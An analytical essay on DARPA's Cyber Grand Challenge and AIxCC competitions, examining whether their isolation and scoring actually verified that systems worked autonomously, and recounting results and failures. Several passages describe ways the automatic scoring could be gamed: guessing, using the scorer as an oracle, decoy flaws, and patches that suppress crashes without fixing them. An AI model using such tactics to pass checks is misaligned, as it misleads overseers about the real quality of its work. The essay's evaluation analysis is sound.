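DARPA's *CGC Rules* (2014) describes the competition network as "closed, monitored". The 2025 network was monitored but only partly closed. In 2016, someone would have had to carry a message across the air gap or connect a cable or wireless device. In 2025, a wrong setting or a forgotten password might have let one through. No spectator could have seen it, because the round ran in data centres weeks before DARPA announced the winners on stage. Rival teams could not watch the machines as they had in the hotel ballroom in 2016.

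DARPA could hardly have used an air gap in AIxCC, because one of its stated goals was to find out what the companies' language models could do, but it could have kept the semifinal's proxy and early deadline when it ran the final. The semifinal gives better evidence than the final that teams could not intervene, because the organisers ran the code themselves and all model requests passed through one point. The 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge final gives even stronger evidence of isolation during play.

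## Did the scoring check autonomy, or only results?

The scoring in both competitions measured only results. The organisers calculated points from what a system submitted, when it submitted it and how the submission performed in tests, and no formula included a term for who had done the work. A patch secretly written by a team member would have earned as many points as the same patch from a machine at the same moment. The formulas did reward speed, which made slow human help less useful, and they discouraged some kinds of guessing. DARPA relied on the isolation measures to keep people out.

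### Points in the 2016 final

As Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018) explain in *House Rules*, their account of designing the CGC scoring, they wanted a score that needed no "expert judgment" of any kind, because people could not have marked so many submissions by hand. For each program in each round of the final, a system's score was

score = availability × security × evaluation

and its total was the sum over all programs and rounds.

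Availability measured how well the system's copy of the program still worked, on a scale from 0 to 1. The organisers ran functional tests on the copy and measured how much slower or larger it had become, then used whichever result was worse. An overhead of up to 5% did not lower the score, while one of 100% or more reduced availability to zero.

Security was 2 if no rival proved a flaw in that copy during the round, and 1 otherwise. Evaluation started at 1 and rose by a sixth for each of the six rivals the system proved a flaw against, so a system that did this to all six doubled its score.

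Suppose a system's copy works perfectly and its attack succeeds against three of the six rivals, which makes its evaluation score 1.5. It earns 1 × 2 × 1.5 = 3 points for that round if no rival breaks into its copy, but only 1 × 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 points if at least one does.

A patch would stop the rival, but availability was zero during the round of downtime, which made the whole product zero, including the points for attacking. Over four rounds under attack, a system that left its program alone would earn 4 × 1.5 = 6 points, while one that patched at once would earn 0 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 9. The two would be level after two rounds, and the patched system would lead from the third. If nobody was attacking, the same patch would only lose the system 3 points.

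The competing systems proved flaws in only 20 of the final's 82 programs, so Price and colleagues conclude that the systems would have done better to patch a program only after a successful attack on it. Several lost points by patching in advance. One replaced all but three of its programs, seemingly whether or not anyone had broken into them.

A system could also score by doing nothing, since an untouched program earned 2 points in every round that nobody broke into it. *The only winning move* (fuzyll, 2016), an analysis of the raw data from the final, reports that Mayhem won despite doing nothing for about the last 30 rounds because it was receiving data too slowly. A high score in this final therefore did not prove that a system had worked throughout, let alone without help.

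The 2015 qualifier used the same three factors, but a system that did nothing scored zero. Each program's author had supplied attacks on it, and a system had to stop at least one of them to score. A system that stopped every attack and kept the program working perfectly earned 2 points. If it also produced a successful proof of its own, its score doubled to 4.

The qualifier's formula did not reward speed, so an answer in the last of the 24 hours was worth as much as one in the first. This was also the event in which team members could access their systems throughout. A person could have broken the rules and worked on a single program for most of the day without losing points for being slow.

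### Points in the 2025 final

For the AIxCC final, DARPA scored each challenge with the formula

challenge score = AM × (discovery + repair + report assessment + bundle)

Systems earn discovery points for proofs of vulnerability and repair points for patches. Report assessment means deciding whether a bug report from the organisers describes a real flaw. A bundle is a system's statement that a proof, a patch and a report, or any two of them, concern the same flaw. The accuracy multiplier (AM) lowers the score when many submissions are wrong.

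At full value, a proof was worth 2 points, a patch 6 and a report assessment 1. DARPA (2025) described this as giving patching three times the weight of finding. Zhang and colleagues explain that a patch solves a developer's problem, whereas a proof only demonstrates that there is one. All three kinds of submission lost value over time:

time factor = 0.5 + time remaining ÷ (2 × total time)

The factor fell steadily from 1 at the start of a challenge to 0.5 at the deadline. For a report assessment, the clock started when the organisers sent the report.

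A system that correctly bundled a proof with a patch earned a bonus of half their combined points. Correctly linking them to one of the organisers' reports added up to 3 more. One wrong link turned the bundle's points into a penalty, so leaving out a doubtful link was the better strategy. Systems could change or delete their bundles freely until the deadline.

Consider a 12-hour challenge in which a system proves a flaw after three hours, patches it after six and correctly bundles the two:

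| Submission | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Proof after 3 hours | 2 × (0.5 + 9/24) | 1.75 |
| Patch after 6 hours | 6 × (0.5 + 6/24) | 4.5 |
| Bundle of both | 0.5 × (1.75 + 4.5) | 3.125 |
| Total before the multiplier | | 9.375 |

The accuracy multiplier depends on r, the number of accurate submissions divided by the number of accurate and inaccurate ones together:

AM = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

The system in the example made three accurate submissions. If it also made one inaccurate submission, r is 3/4, AM is 0.996 and the score is 9.34. If it made nine inaccurate submissions, r is 3/12, AM is 0.684 and the score falls to 6.41.

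### What an hour of human help would have cost

In a 12-hour challenge, each hour of delay took 1/24, or about 4%, off the full value of a proof or patch, which for a patch was a quarter of a point. In a six-hour challenge, each hour took off about 8%.

If the system in the example had found the flaw but failed to repair it, it would have finished with the 1.75 points for its proof. If somebody with secret access had then written the patch by hand and submitted it after seven hours, an hour later than the machine did in the original example, the patch would have earned 4.25 points and the bundle 3, for a total of 9. The help would have raised the score by more than seven points, despite the extra hour, which would have taken off less than half a point.

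Having a person check the machine's work would also have raised the score. In the version with nine wrong submissions, if someone had held everything back for an hour and thrown out the mistakes, the proof, patch and bundle would each have been worth slightly less, but the multiplier would have returned to 1 and the score would have risen from 6.41 to 8.88.

Nobody could have recognised either kind of help from the result, because a machine that took seven hours to write its own patch could have received the same total of 9. A person could also have helped with some fast submissions. CyberScoop reports that the systems in the 2025 final patched flaws in an average of 45 minutes, which is long enough for an expert to fix a simple bug or approve a machine's draft.

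Very good or very bad scores might still have made the organisers suspicious. If a system solved dozens of challenges within minutes, it would be hard to explain that as the work of a person typing. If a system's score stops rising for days, as happened to two of the leading teams in 2025, its team probably has no access to it. But a person could have helped a system that was running well without producing either pattern in its scores.

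### Whether short rounds did more

Speed mattered much more in the 2016 final. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge CFE Event Plan* (2016) set each round at about 270 seconds of play, with breaks in between. Rounds averaged just under six minutes including breaks, based on start and end times recorded by Lunge Technology, so an hour's delay meant missing about ten rounds of points.

How much this mattered depended on how long a program stayed in play. With 82 programs over 96 rounds and no more than 30 in play at once, the average program lasted at most 35 rounds, or about three hours and twenty minutes. A person who took an hour to write an attack on such a program would have lost about 30% of the points the attack could earn, while up to 29 other programs also needed attention.

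| Event | Cost of finishing a piece of work an hour later |
|---|---|
| 2015 qualifier | Nothing, if it still met the deadline |
| 2016 final | About ten rounds of points |
| 2025 final, 12-hour challenge | About 4% of full value |
| 2025 final, six-hour challenge | About 8% of full value |

The short rounds would have discouraged a team from analysing programs by hand, but they would have done little to prevent quick human help, which could have been more valuable. Mayhem was idle for nearly three hours, and a restart might have got it working again in minutes.

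Price and colleagues describe another system that replaced each program only once, even when the scoring software reported that the replacement had zero availability. The team later said it had made a last-minute decision to remove the code for responding to such reports. A person reading the reports could have restored the original program without losing any points, because a program with zero availability was already scoring zero.

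A person could also have helped by telling a system to stop patching programs that nobody was attacking. That advice takes seconds to give, and it would have saved several teams points. The round length could not prevent this, and DARPA did not rely on it to do so. According to the event plan, the purpose of the air gap was to enforce autonomy.

### Guessing

A system with few good answers can submit many doubtful ones and hope that some are right. It can also use the scorer as an oracle, submitting guesses to learn from the responses which are correct. Neither tactic needs a person, but both would make the system look better at analysing software than it is.

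CGC did little to stop guessing in attacks. A system could launch up to ten attacks per round against each program on each rival's server, and failed attacks were not penalised. When one team's system had no working attack, it guessed at random the secret value it was supposed to read from the rival's memory, and it once guessed correctly. Failed attacks could also be useful, since the rival had to spend resources analysing the traffic and might miss a real attack hidden in it.

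For the 2024 semifinal, DARPA introduced an accuracy multiplier to penalise guessing and using the scorer as an oracle. It depended on the number of wrong submissions over the whole event, including duplicates. To prove a flaw, a system also had to identify the code change that introduced it, so a crash alone was not enough. The scorer reported whether a patch had applied and whether the program still built, but not whether the flaw was gone, so a system could not keep adjusting a patch until the scorer accepted it.

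In the 2025 final, the multiplier depended on the share of wrong submissions in each challenge, and the first few mistakes barely lowered the score. In the worked example, the first wrong submission lowers it by 0.04 points and the tenth by 0.32. It could therefore make sense for a system with three accurate submissions to risk a doubtful patch worth several points, even one with only a small chance of being right, but not to do so repeatedly.

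Zhang and colleagues say that the organisers wanted to discourage spam but tolerate reasonable error rates, so that teams would try new techniques. A system with 50% accuracy lost only about 6% of its score for a challenge, and one with 40% accuracy lost about 13%. The penalty could still decide a close contest, and Theori missed second place because of it.

The organisers also decided which duplicate submissions counted against accuracy. A second proof of the same flaw did not, because extra proofs are useful for testing patches, but a second patch usually did, because a maintainer would have to read both. DARPA selected the smallest set of patches that fixed the most flaws, preferring specific patches to broad ones. It counted the rest as inaccurate, so a system could not raise its score by submitting many versions of one repair.

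### Patches that break the program

To check that patched programs still worked, the CGC organisers had each program's author supply software that could generate thousands of tests. They also used limits on memory and processing time to favour repairs of specific flaws over general defences that only made flaws harder to exploit.

This second aim partly failed. Because even a modest addition to such small programs looked like a large overhead, the organisers had padded each one with an unused PDF file and a calculation on its contents. Teams could discover before the final that both were safe to delete. Their systems could then remove them and add general defences without using more memory or time than the original program.

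AIxCC tested patches with each project's existing public tests and with tests the organisers wrote. A patch that failed them scored no points, but the system could resubmit without an accuracy penalty. DARPA allowed this because real developers often submit a change, see a test fail and try again, and because a system might not have been able to run the tests itself.

It was harder to tell whether a patch had removed the flaw or only blocked one input. After the deadline, the organisers grouped all the proofs for a challenge, including their own, by the flaw each one triggered. A patch had to stop every crash in the group for its flaw. In an example in DARPA's guide, three systems and the organisers produce five proofs of one flaw in total, and a patch that stops only four earns nothing.

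daniel.haxx.se's *AIxCC curl details* (2025), a post by the maintainer of one of the projects in the final, describes this as competitors trying to poke holes in each other's patches. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) similarly says that teams could use proofs to bypass rivals' patches and reduce their accuracy. That was the effect, but the systems were not examining each other's patches as they had in 2016. Zhang and colleagues list a format in which systems attack competitors' patches among the ideas that AIxCC did not try. A system submitted its proofs to earn points for discovery, and the organisers then tested everyone's patches against them.

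This was a much better test than the 2024 semifinal's, in which each patch had to fix a flaw that the same system had already proved. The better test let a system earn points for repairing a flaw that it could not trigger itself. But it worked best for flaws that several systems had found. If only one system and the organisers had a proof, a narrow patch had to block fewer inputs to pass.

A patch could pass all these tests and still be wrong. After the competition, Zhang and colleagues tested two simpler patching tools on the final's planted flaws. One was Claude Code, a general coding agent from Anthropic, and the other was a small specialised tool. The researchers gave both tools the correct proofs and crash logs and ran both on a model from February 2025. Of Claude Code's 53 patches, 20 passed every automatic check but turned out to be wrong when people read them, as did 26 of the specialised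 tool's 57.

Some of these patches suppressed the crash without repairing its cause. For an infinite loop, for instance, a tool might add a fixed limit on repetitions. Another patch stopped a crash in an image library but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colours, which no test detected. Two reviewers checked each patch, and the work took two person-weeks.

This experiment did not use the finalists' systems, most of which made such mistakes less often. Even so, if a wrong patch had already passed the tests, a person who replaced it with a correct one might have gained no points and would have lost some to the delay. The scoring therefore did not measure some of the most valuable work a person could do.

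### Where people still judged

The CGC organisers used their judgement when designing the scoring formula, then tried to keep it out of the results. A hash in the event plan committed DARPA to the formula before play began. The organisers also took great care to make the scores repeatable. Rerunning a round with the same inputs was supposed to produce the same scores, so a verifier could check a result by recalculating it.

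People did this checking in 2016. DARPA announced preliminary results on the evening of the final and planned to validate them overnight, though validating third place took longer. For the qualifier, DARPA had proposed a tie-break that recalculated the scores in five ways. It would rank teams by expert judgement only if they were still tied after all five.

Purely automatic scoring also allows tricks that a judge might reject. One CGC team wrote attacks that first proved the flaw and then sent the rival's program into an endless loop, which used up processing time on the rival's server and could slow its other programs, lowering their availability. Another team added a decoy flaw to most of its replacement programs. The flaw was easy to find but impossible to reach on the competition's hardware, and several rivals wasted attacks on it. Price and colleagues had tried to anticipate such strategies,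 but they call the endless loop "a clever hack" and mention no penalty.

AIxCC scoring gave people more room to intervene. DARPA's semifinal guide called for mainly automatic scoring "with manual review as needed". The organisers had no prepared tests for real flaws they had not planted, so they were to evaluate patches for those flaws after the event.

DARPA described three stages of evaluation for the final. The scoring software first checked that a submission was complete, then tested it automatically, for example by rerunning a proof. Analysis and audits, which could include human review, followed after the round. Patches were to go through further checks of their "quality and integrity".

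Some of the rules were hard to apply without such a review, because a reviewer has to decide whether a strange patch is a trick or just a poor repair. DARPA banned what it called Superman defences, which are unrealistic patches that only hide a flaw. In its example, a program wrongly releases the same piece of memory twice, and the patch stops it from ever releasing memory. The patched program might pass its tests and then slowly run out of memory in use. DARPA also banned patches that hid a crash from the tools that detect it, and any attempt to exploit the scoring formula without addressing flaws.

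It is unclear how often reviewers overruled the automatic results in 2025. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future competitions evaluate semantic correctness, meaning whether a patch preserves what the program should do, so the reviewers probably did not judge every patch as strictly as the researchers did in their experiment.

Only the audits in the evaluation could have exposed human help. DARPA said the audits would check that teams had followed both the stated restrictions and the "underlying ethos" of the competition. Auditors needed records of connections and of activity inside the systems for this, because a list of correct patches and submission times would not show who had written the patches.

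## What human work did the rules still allow?

The rules let people do almost anything except act during play. Teams spent years building their systems, fixed their strategies in advance and repaired faults after each rehearsal. The organisers chose the software, made sure it could be built and, in AIxCC, supplied harnesses that showed the systems where to feed in their inputs. After play, people checked the real flaws the machines had found before reporting them. The harnesses were probably the biggest help in AIxCC, because the systems did not have to work out where an attacker could get in.

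### What the teams built in

About 15 members of 42-b3yond-6ug worked full time on its system for the final, according to lkmidas, and the team also hired a few programmers from industry. DARPA gave each finalist $100,000 of cloud computing for development alone. Some of the expertise dated back to CGC. Trail of Bits notes that Lacrosse reworked a system it had built almost ten years earlier, and a member of Theori says in the podcast episode DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025) that they were on the team that won in 2016. The team All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain (Fuzzing Brain) wrote about 90% of its code with AI assistance.

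People had also made many of the choices that the systems appeared to make during a round. Team Atlanta told its language models that they were security researchers, sometimes at Google DeepMind, and kept whichever prompting tricks worked in its tests. Theori built tools that its models could use to get answers about the code, and tried to avoid giving the models a command line. *Atlantis Infrastructure* describes how Team Atlanta divided its $50,000 model budget before the round, setting aside $12,375 for writing patches, $500 for judging bug reports and the rest for finding flaws.

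Five of the seven finalists collected example inputs for their fuzzers in advance. A fuzzer alters these examples to test a program, so good ones help it a lot. A slightly damaged PDF, for instance, can reach code deep inside a PDF reader that may reject random bytes at once. Zhang and colleagues say the teams gathered examples from public sources such as GitHub and OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously fuzzes open-source software. Their systems then matched the examples to each harness.

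Team 42-b3yond-6ug collected inputs that had triggered publicly known flaws and sorted them by project and file type. These inputs may have been especially useful because the organisers had modelled most of their planted flaws on old bugs. It is unclear how many flaws the systems found this way, because each system combined many techniques and the records rarely show which one succeeded.

Each team also decided before the round whether its system would risk its accuracy by patching flaws it had never managed to trigger:

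| Team | When its system submitted a patch without a proof |
|---|---|
| Team Atlanta, Trail of Bits, Shellphish, 42-b3yond-6ug | Never |
| Theori | After at least 45 minutes, and at most two for each patch backed by a proof |
| Fuzzing Brain | After half the time had passed |
| Lacrosse | 30 minutes before the deadline |

The waiting times come from Zhang and colleagues. Theori's two-to-one limit comes from Trail of Bits, which based its account on interviews and called it a best guess. Team Atlanta's system could write such patches, but the team turned that feature off after much debate and testing on its own benchmark.

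Theori would have finished second without its accuracy penalty of 16.3 points. The team's policy on unproven patches may have contributed to the penalty, but Zhang and colleagues point to bursts of invalid patches on one or two challenges, probably because the system wrote patches in parallel without removing enough duplicates. Either way, the cause was a design decision made before the round, which nobody could change once the penalties began.

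### What the rehearsals caught

CGC had two practice events before its 2015 qualifier, scheduled for 2 December 2014 and 16 April 2015. Chemical Facility Security News (2013) reported that DARPA would score them but not count the results towards the qualifier. DARPA also warned teams before the qualifier about the mistake of including an empty write instruction in a proof of vulnerability, so that they could make sure their systems didn't make it.

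The AIxCC exhibition rounds were much closer to the real event because teams could not access their systems during each round. The rounds opened on 1 April, 6 May and 5 June 2025, and had 2, 18 and 26 challenges respectively.

Trail of Bits' *Buckle Up, Buttercup* (2025) reports that the company's system, Buttercup, found and patched a flaw in both challenges of the first round. In the second round, it stopped after three of the 18 challenges because of a problem with the length of a filename. If that round had been the scored one, Buttercup would have looked barely able to find bugs, yet it succeeded on every challenge when the team later reran the round. In the third round, it found or patched flaws in 20 of the 26 challenges.

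42-b3yond-6ug's system had trouble with scale. In the first round, its fuzzers built up so many inputs that compressing and unpacking them took too long, and some fuzzers stopped working halfway. The part that checked crashes couldn't keep up with the fuzzers. Another tool failed on code written in a newer version of C. In the second round, the system hit the model companies' limits on how fast it could send queries, and the software that carried messages between its parts crashed under the load. The team had missed these problems because its own tests were much smaller.

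Team Atlanta ran into model outages and exhausted quotas during the exhibition rounds, and built ways to cope with them. It also held four rehearsals of its own and prepared more than 50 practice challenges. This testing did not reveal a bug that the team caught just before the deadline. To avoid altering harnesses, the team's patching component skipped any file with "fuzz" in its path. In a last test with the organisers' software, every challenge was in a folder with "ossfuzz" in its name, so the component patched nothing.

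The team phoned colleagues in South Korea in the middle of the night and fixed the bug within an hour. The team later found that none of the challenges in the scored round had the prefix, so the bug might have done little harm.

The organisers also needed rehearsals, and ran several internal rounds between January and March 2025. Zhang and colleagues say the exhibition rounds led both organisers and teams to make changes that prevented failures in the final. But no official rehearsal could expose the faulty patch submitter in 42-b3yond-6ug's system, because the team wrote it in response to scoring rulings that came out around the third exhibition round.

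### How the organisers made the task easier

CGC's small, purpose-written programs all ran in the same way, so no system had to deal with the variety of ordinary software.

AIxCC used real projects, but the organisers did much of the setup. They listed software important to critical infrastructure and healthcare, then worked with the OSS-Fuzz team to add projects that OSS-Fuzz did not yet support. Each scored challenge came with a standard way to build the software, and the 24 projects had 301 harnesses in total.

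Getting a working build can be difficult. For its own tests, 42-b3yond-6ug collected more than 200 known bugs from over 80 OSS-Fuzz projects but ended up with only about 80 bugs from 40 projects, partly because some of the others would not build with the competition's tools or from a local copy of the code. The finalists' systems also had trouble when a scored challenge departed from the usual setup. For example, the challenges based on PDFBox, a library for PDF files, downloaded their own copy of a fuzzer, bypassing the tools the systems had installed.

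A harness helps even more. Whoever writes one for the clinic's booking program has already noticed that the patient's name comes from a stranger and could be dangerous. They have worked out what the program needs before it can copy a name and how to pass one in, so the system only has to supply the bytes. The organisers provided 47 harnesses for Wireshark, the largest of the projects.

The harness also determined what counted as success, because DARPA defined a vulnerability in the final as a flaw that enables "a harness-reachable crash". A system could therefore test any guess by running it through the harness. Sanitizers, which are checks added when the software is built, widened this definition by turning some other kinds of misbehaviour into crashes.

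If a clinic's program let patients read each other's appointments by changing a number in a web address, it would still run normally without crashing. Someone would have to know that appointments are private to see the problem, and AIxCC did not test whether a system could work that out.

Zhang and colleagues provide a rough measure of how much a harness helps. They ran an ordinary fuzzer, with no language model, on the harnesses that led to planted flaws. It found 34 of the 63 flaws in three attempts of up to six hours each. The finalists' systems had less help, because no one identified which harnesses led to flaws, and a single project could have as many as 55 harnesses.

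Code changes were another strong hint. In some challenges, the systems had to find flaws introduced by a recent change. When the organisers had planted the flaw, that change was at most 1,407 lines long. These challenges contained 15 of the 22 planted flaws that the systems found and the ordinary fuzzer missed. This hint is more realistic than the choice of a harness, though, because a maintainer reviewing a change also knows which lines are new.

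Zhang and colleagues list "full autonomy" as one direction for future competitions, meaning that systems would generate their own harnesses and handle arbitrary build systems. DARPA made a small start with the five unscored challenges that had no harnesses, but work on them was voluntary and came with no extra budget. After the final, DARPA released SHERPA, a separate tool that generates harnesses automatically. Machines may therefore be able to do some of this work, but the scored results don't show how well.

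### Limits on preparation

DARPA tried to stop teams from preparing answers to particular challenges. In AIxCC, it did not reveal any challenges, or the projects behind them, before a round began. It also withheld some information in CGC. When a team asked in the *CGC FAQ* how many of its rivals would run identical copies of a program, so that it could optimise its system for them, DARPA answered "Unknown."

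AIxCC teams could still narrow down which projects DARPA might choose. They knew the challenges would be C and Java projects compatible with OSS-Fuzz, whose project list is public, so a team could prepare inputs for many of those projects.

Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* explains that DARPA banned lookup-table models, so teams could not train custom models to memorise historical vulnerabilities. The input collections came fairly close to this, especially one sorted by project. They seem to have been within the rules because the ban covered models and because the systems used old inputs as starting points for fuzzing. An old input earned no points unless it crashed the new code.

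Another rule prohibited systems from detecting the organisers' edits. DARPA planted flaws in its copies of public projects, so a system could have compared a copy with the original to get a short list of suspicious lines without understanding any of them. DARPA banned this comparison, along with software that recognises an author's style. Neither method would help a maintainer, who has no clean copy to compare with.

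Teams could still learn the organisers' habits by studying the exhibition challenges afterwards. lkmidas noticed that some flaws appeared only if the input contained an invented string such as "crashycrashy". Zhang and colleagues found a few planted backdoors in the scored round that were marked with the word "flag", as in a hacking contest. Telling a system to look for such markers would probably have broken the rule, but a team that tuned its system on the exhibition challenges might have gained some of the same advantage unintentionally.

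### Reporting the real flaws

The systems also found zero-days, which people reported to maintainers. Woeste's *Hack to the Future* describes this work from inside the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), which coordinated much of it. OSTIF chose the security company Ada Logics to check 27 possible flaws. Ada Logics reproduced all of them, but this took discussions with the teams and Kudu Dynamics, a company that worked with the organisers, and several rounds of testing. Woeste says the checks were meant to distinguish these reports from the many poor ones that maintainers receive.

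Some of the 27 did not need a security report. Maintainers had already fixed several, and OSS-Fuzz had already found another. Others were not what the project considers security problems. For example, Apache POI, a library for office documents, warns users to expect "any type of Exception" when it processes a file, so it does not count such a crash as a vulnerability.

Theori's *Inside the brain of a hacking robot* describes a similar problem in a practice round. Theori's system crashed the database SQLite in many ways that the organisers had not planted. Most were not critical to security, but at least two were, and SQLite's developers fixed those on 5 August. A reproducible crash could earn points in the competition, but people still had to decide which crashes mattered. Woeste suggests that future systems could do part of this by checking their findings against a project's documentation.

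### Whether preparation counts against autonomy

One view is that this preparation was ordinary engineering, and that a system designed by people can still work autonomously. The AIxCC teams did not know where the planted flaws were or which projects contained them, so their systems had to find the flaws themselves. The teams also used the same preparation for all 48 scored challenges. DARPA took a similar view of CGC. Its *Finalist Event Information* made attendance at the 2016 final optional for team members, because a system programmed to compete autonomously "may compete on its own".

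The other view is that the scores measured people and machines together, with the people doing their part in advance. Buttercup's second exhibition round supports this. After its engineers dealt with a filename problem, the system went from processing three challenges to succeeding on all 18, and no one had to touch it during play. Human work also continued after a system ran well. lkmidas recalls that whenever the organisers changed the rules, the interfaces or the way they built the software, something in the team's system broke and took a day or two to repair. Such systems may need similar upkeep outside the competition, since ordinary software projects also change all the time.

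For the scored rounds, the first view is more convincing, since the machines found and patched flaws that nobody on their teams had seen. But this doesn't show that the same machines could maintain software for long without people. Chin, Kim and colleagues report that all seven published systems are largely unusable outside their original teams, because each depends on competition infrastructure that no longer exists. The researchers moved Atlantis, the winning system, to a new framework that runs on local computers, where it found ten previously unknown bugs in eight projects. Its abilities did carry over to other software, but only after people had moved it.

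## What did the machines achieve alone in 2016?

In the final of the Cyber Grand Challenge, seven systems played for nine hours without human help. Together they proved flaws in 20 of 82 programs, although the organisers had planted flaws in all of them. Mayhem won even though it stopped working properly about halfway through, because the scoring favoured systems that left their programs alone. A system that did nothing would have come third. The machines carried out the whole job unaided, from finding a flaw to patching it, but only on small programs for a simplified operating system.

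### The 2015 qualifier

The 28 teams in the qualifier found flaws in more than 99 of its 131 programs, according to Legitimate Business Syndicate. DARPA (2015) reported that the teams together fixed all 590 flaws that the contest's developers knew about. It also said that most hacking contests give experts 48 hours for about 10 pieces of software, whereas these systems had 24 hours for all 131.

Those totals combine every team's work, and individual systems did much less. Shellphish built its entry in two and a half weeks. Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues (2018) recall in *Mechanical Phish* that it crashed 42 programs and protected 49, which was enough to reach the final. Trail of Bits' *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015) describes a system that found flaws in 65 programs and rewrote 94, but finished ninth. All these systems also had people on hand to restart them.

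### Results of the final

Mayhem, Xandra and Mechanical Phish won first, second and third prize in DARPA's audited results. In the data fuzyll analysed, 15 programs were in play in almost every round, half the permitted maximum, so the average program stayed in for about 17 rounds. DARPA multiplied the result of its scoring formula by 100, so an unmodified program that nobody broke into earned 200 points a round.

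| System | Final score | Programs it broke into | Programs rivals broke into | Points gained or lost by defending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 270,042 | 11 | 16 | +8,372 |
| Xandra | 262,036 | 4 | 14 | +1,630 |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 | 15 | 12 | −12,146 |
| Rubeus | 251,759 | 6 | 15 | −10,429 |
| Galactica | 247,534 | 9 | 16 | −17,197 |
| Jima | 246,437 | 2 | 18 | −10,659 |
| Crspy | 236,248 | 6 | 17 | −24,690 |

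The scores and program counts come from *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017). The last column comes from *A League of Extraordinary Machines*, a talk by Davidson, the leader of Xandra's team.

Mechanical Phish broke into the most programs and lost the fewest to its rivals, yet it came third. Xandra ranked first in preventing attacks but fourth in proving flaws, according to *Xandra* (Nguyen-Tuong, 2018). Davidson ranks Mayhem sixth in both attack and defence, and first in keeping its programs running well. The low ranks understate how well Mayhem performed when it was working, because they include the hours when it barely was. In the first 49 rounds, it broke into 10 programs, while the next best system broke into six.

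Most of the proven flaws were of an old and well-understood kind. The organiser Chris Eagle says in a message reproduced in *DARPA CGC Recap* (Auto, 2017) that the majority were stack overflows, like the one caused by an overlong patient name in the clinic's booking program. He counts only one genuine success in attacking the heap, the memory that a program requests while it runs. Each program managed its heap in its own way, which was new to the systems. But the systems exploited unintended flaws in at least five of the 20 programs. The crowd cheered when Xandra found a flaw that DARPA's programmers didn't know about, according to the University of Virginia's *UVA Computer Scientists Win $1 Million in National Cybersecurity Challenge*.

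### From crash to proof

The systems found many more crashes than they could use. Mechanical Phish found crashes that looked exploitable in over 40 programs but produced working attacks for only 15.

To find crashes, it combined fuzzing with symbolic execution, which treats the input as unknowns and works out equations for the values that would take the program down a given path. The fuzzer did most of the searching. When it got stuck at a check that random inputs rarely pass, such as a password, symbolic execution calculated an input that would pass. Mayhem worked similarly. Brumley (2018), in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*, reports that fuzzing found 67% of Mayhem's bugs and symbolic execution the rest, though symbolic execution had often led the fuzzer to the right place.

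Mechanical Phish then had to turn the crash into control of the program. When an overlong name caused the crash, it traced which letters had overwritten the address of the next instruction. It added equations requiring those letters to spell the address of its own code, and a solver calculated a name that satisfied them all. It had methods like this for four types of crash.

A human attacker often uses other features of a program to arrange its memory before exploiting a flaw, because the flaw may not be useful otherwise. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues say that their system could not do this and relied on the fuzzer's input having already left the memory in the right state. They also blame errors in their own code for some of the missing attacks.

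Mechanical Phish's patches were less precise than its attacks. It added general protections to the whole program instead of repairing the particular flaw it had found. These protections often left the flaw in place but made it impossible to exploit. Mechanical Phish produced patches for 78 of the 82 programs but had to withdraw 17 of them, 10 because they broke the program and 7 because they slowed it too much. In tests before the final, fewer than 2% of its patches had failed in these ways.

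### How Mayhem failed and still won

Mayhem normally sent traffic to its rivals in every round, even without a working attack, to give them more to analyse. During the final, its builders at ForAllSecure noticed one round, then another, in which it had sent nothing. In Vamosi's podcast *Inside DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge*, they recall checking its power use and temperature, which suggested that it was still under heavy load. They asked DARPA to reboot it, and DARPA refused.

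DARPA's Mike Walker says in the same podcast that the referees paused the game to investigate. They found no fault in the hardware or the competition's own software, and the recovery rule did not cover a system that had stopped playing. Walker concluded that "sometimes that means autonomous systems fail."

Nobody has established the exact cause. Officials told the team that Mayhem was trying to submit work for rounds that had already ended, which the competition's software rejected. Mayhem was apparently receiving data faster than it could process it, so it kept falling further behind. One team member suggests that a failing disk had slowed its main database, though the referees' findings count against this. Another thinks that something slowed the system after several hours, and that the team missed the problem because they had never run a match that long.

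DARPA's practice sessions would not have revealed such a problem. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues say the sessions lasted about 30 minutes, or five rounds, and started without warning. One began while Shellphish was moving its database, so team members started the system's components by hand and tracked the data on paper, which they could not have done in the final.

Team Shellphish dates Mayhem's last successful attack to round 49, which would have been early in the afternoon. fuzyll estimates about 30 idle rounds, which would put the failure later, at around round 66. Both could be right if Mayhem slowed down first and stopped later. According to the podcast, one of Mayhem's submissions got through near the end despite being about 10 rounds out of date, because the program it was for was still in play.

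According to fuzyll's figures, Mayhem led Xandra by 9,544 points at the end of round 49. Over the remaining 46 rounds, Xandra scored 126,566 points and Mayhem 125,028, so Xandra closed the gap by only 1,538 points. The other five systems all scored less than Mayhem over those rounds, even though Mayhem was malfunctioning. Few attacks were succeeding by then, and most of Mayhem's programs were the organisers' original versions, which worked perfectly.

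Mayhem was lucky in when it failed. Between rounds 7 and 22, when attacks were more common, it averaged about 3,075 points a round, while an idle system would have averaged about 2,460. If Mayhem had failed at the start of that period, it would have lost nearly 9,800 points, more than its final margin of victory.

### Faults in other systems

Mechanical Phish had several faults that its team could probably have fixed quickly. A check left in the code by accident stopped it from attacking any challenge made up of several programs. Another bug made it download all the recorded network traffic again every minute, so it analysed traffic for only the first 15 rounds. It also sometimes submitted different patches for the same program in successive rounds, and each one caused another round of downtime.

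Team Shellphish's machine did worst after it patched a program in round 39. The measured performance of all its other patched programs dropped sharply, so it withdrew every patch. Over the next three rounds it scored 3,808 points, when doing nothing would have earned 8,700. Team Shellphish attributes the drop in performance to a fault in DARPA's measurements. Price and colleagues describe an unnamed team, whose habits match Shellphish's, that withdrew sound patches because one of its programs was overloading the server it shared with the others. In either case, a person might have noticed that all the programs slowed down at once and withdrawn only the newest patch.

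Rubeus had a similar collapse in rounds 26 to 29, scoring only 744 points in its worst round. Over those four rounds, it scored about 6,300 points less than an idle system would have, and it missed third place and the $750,000 prize by 2,693 points. The cause is unclear, but Team Shellphish heard from Rubeus's builders that one program's performance had affected others in Rubeus too.

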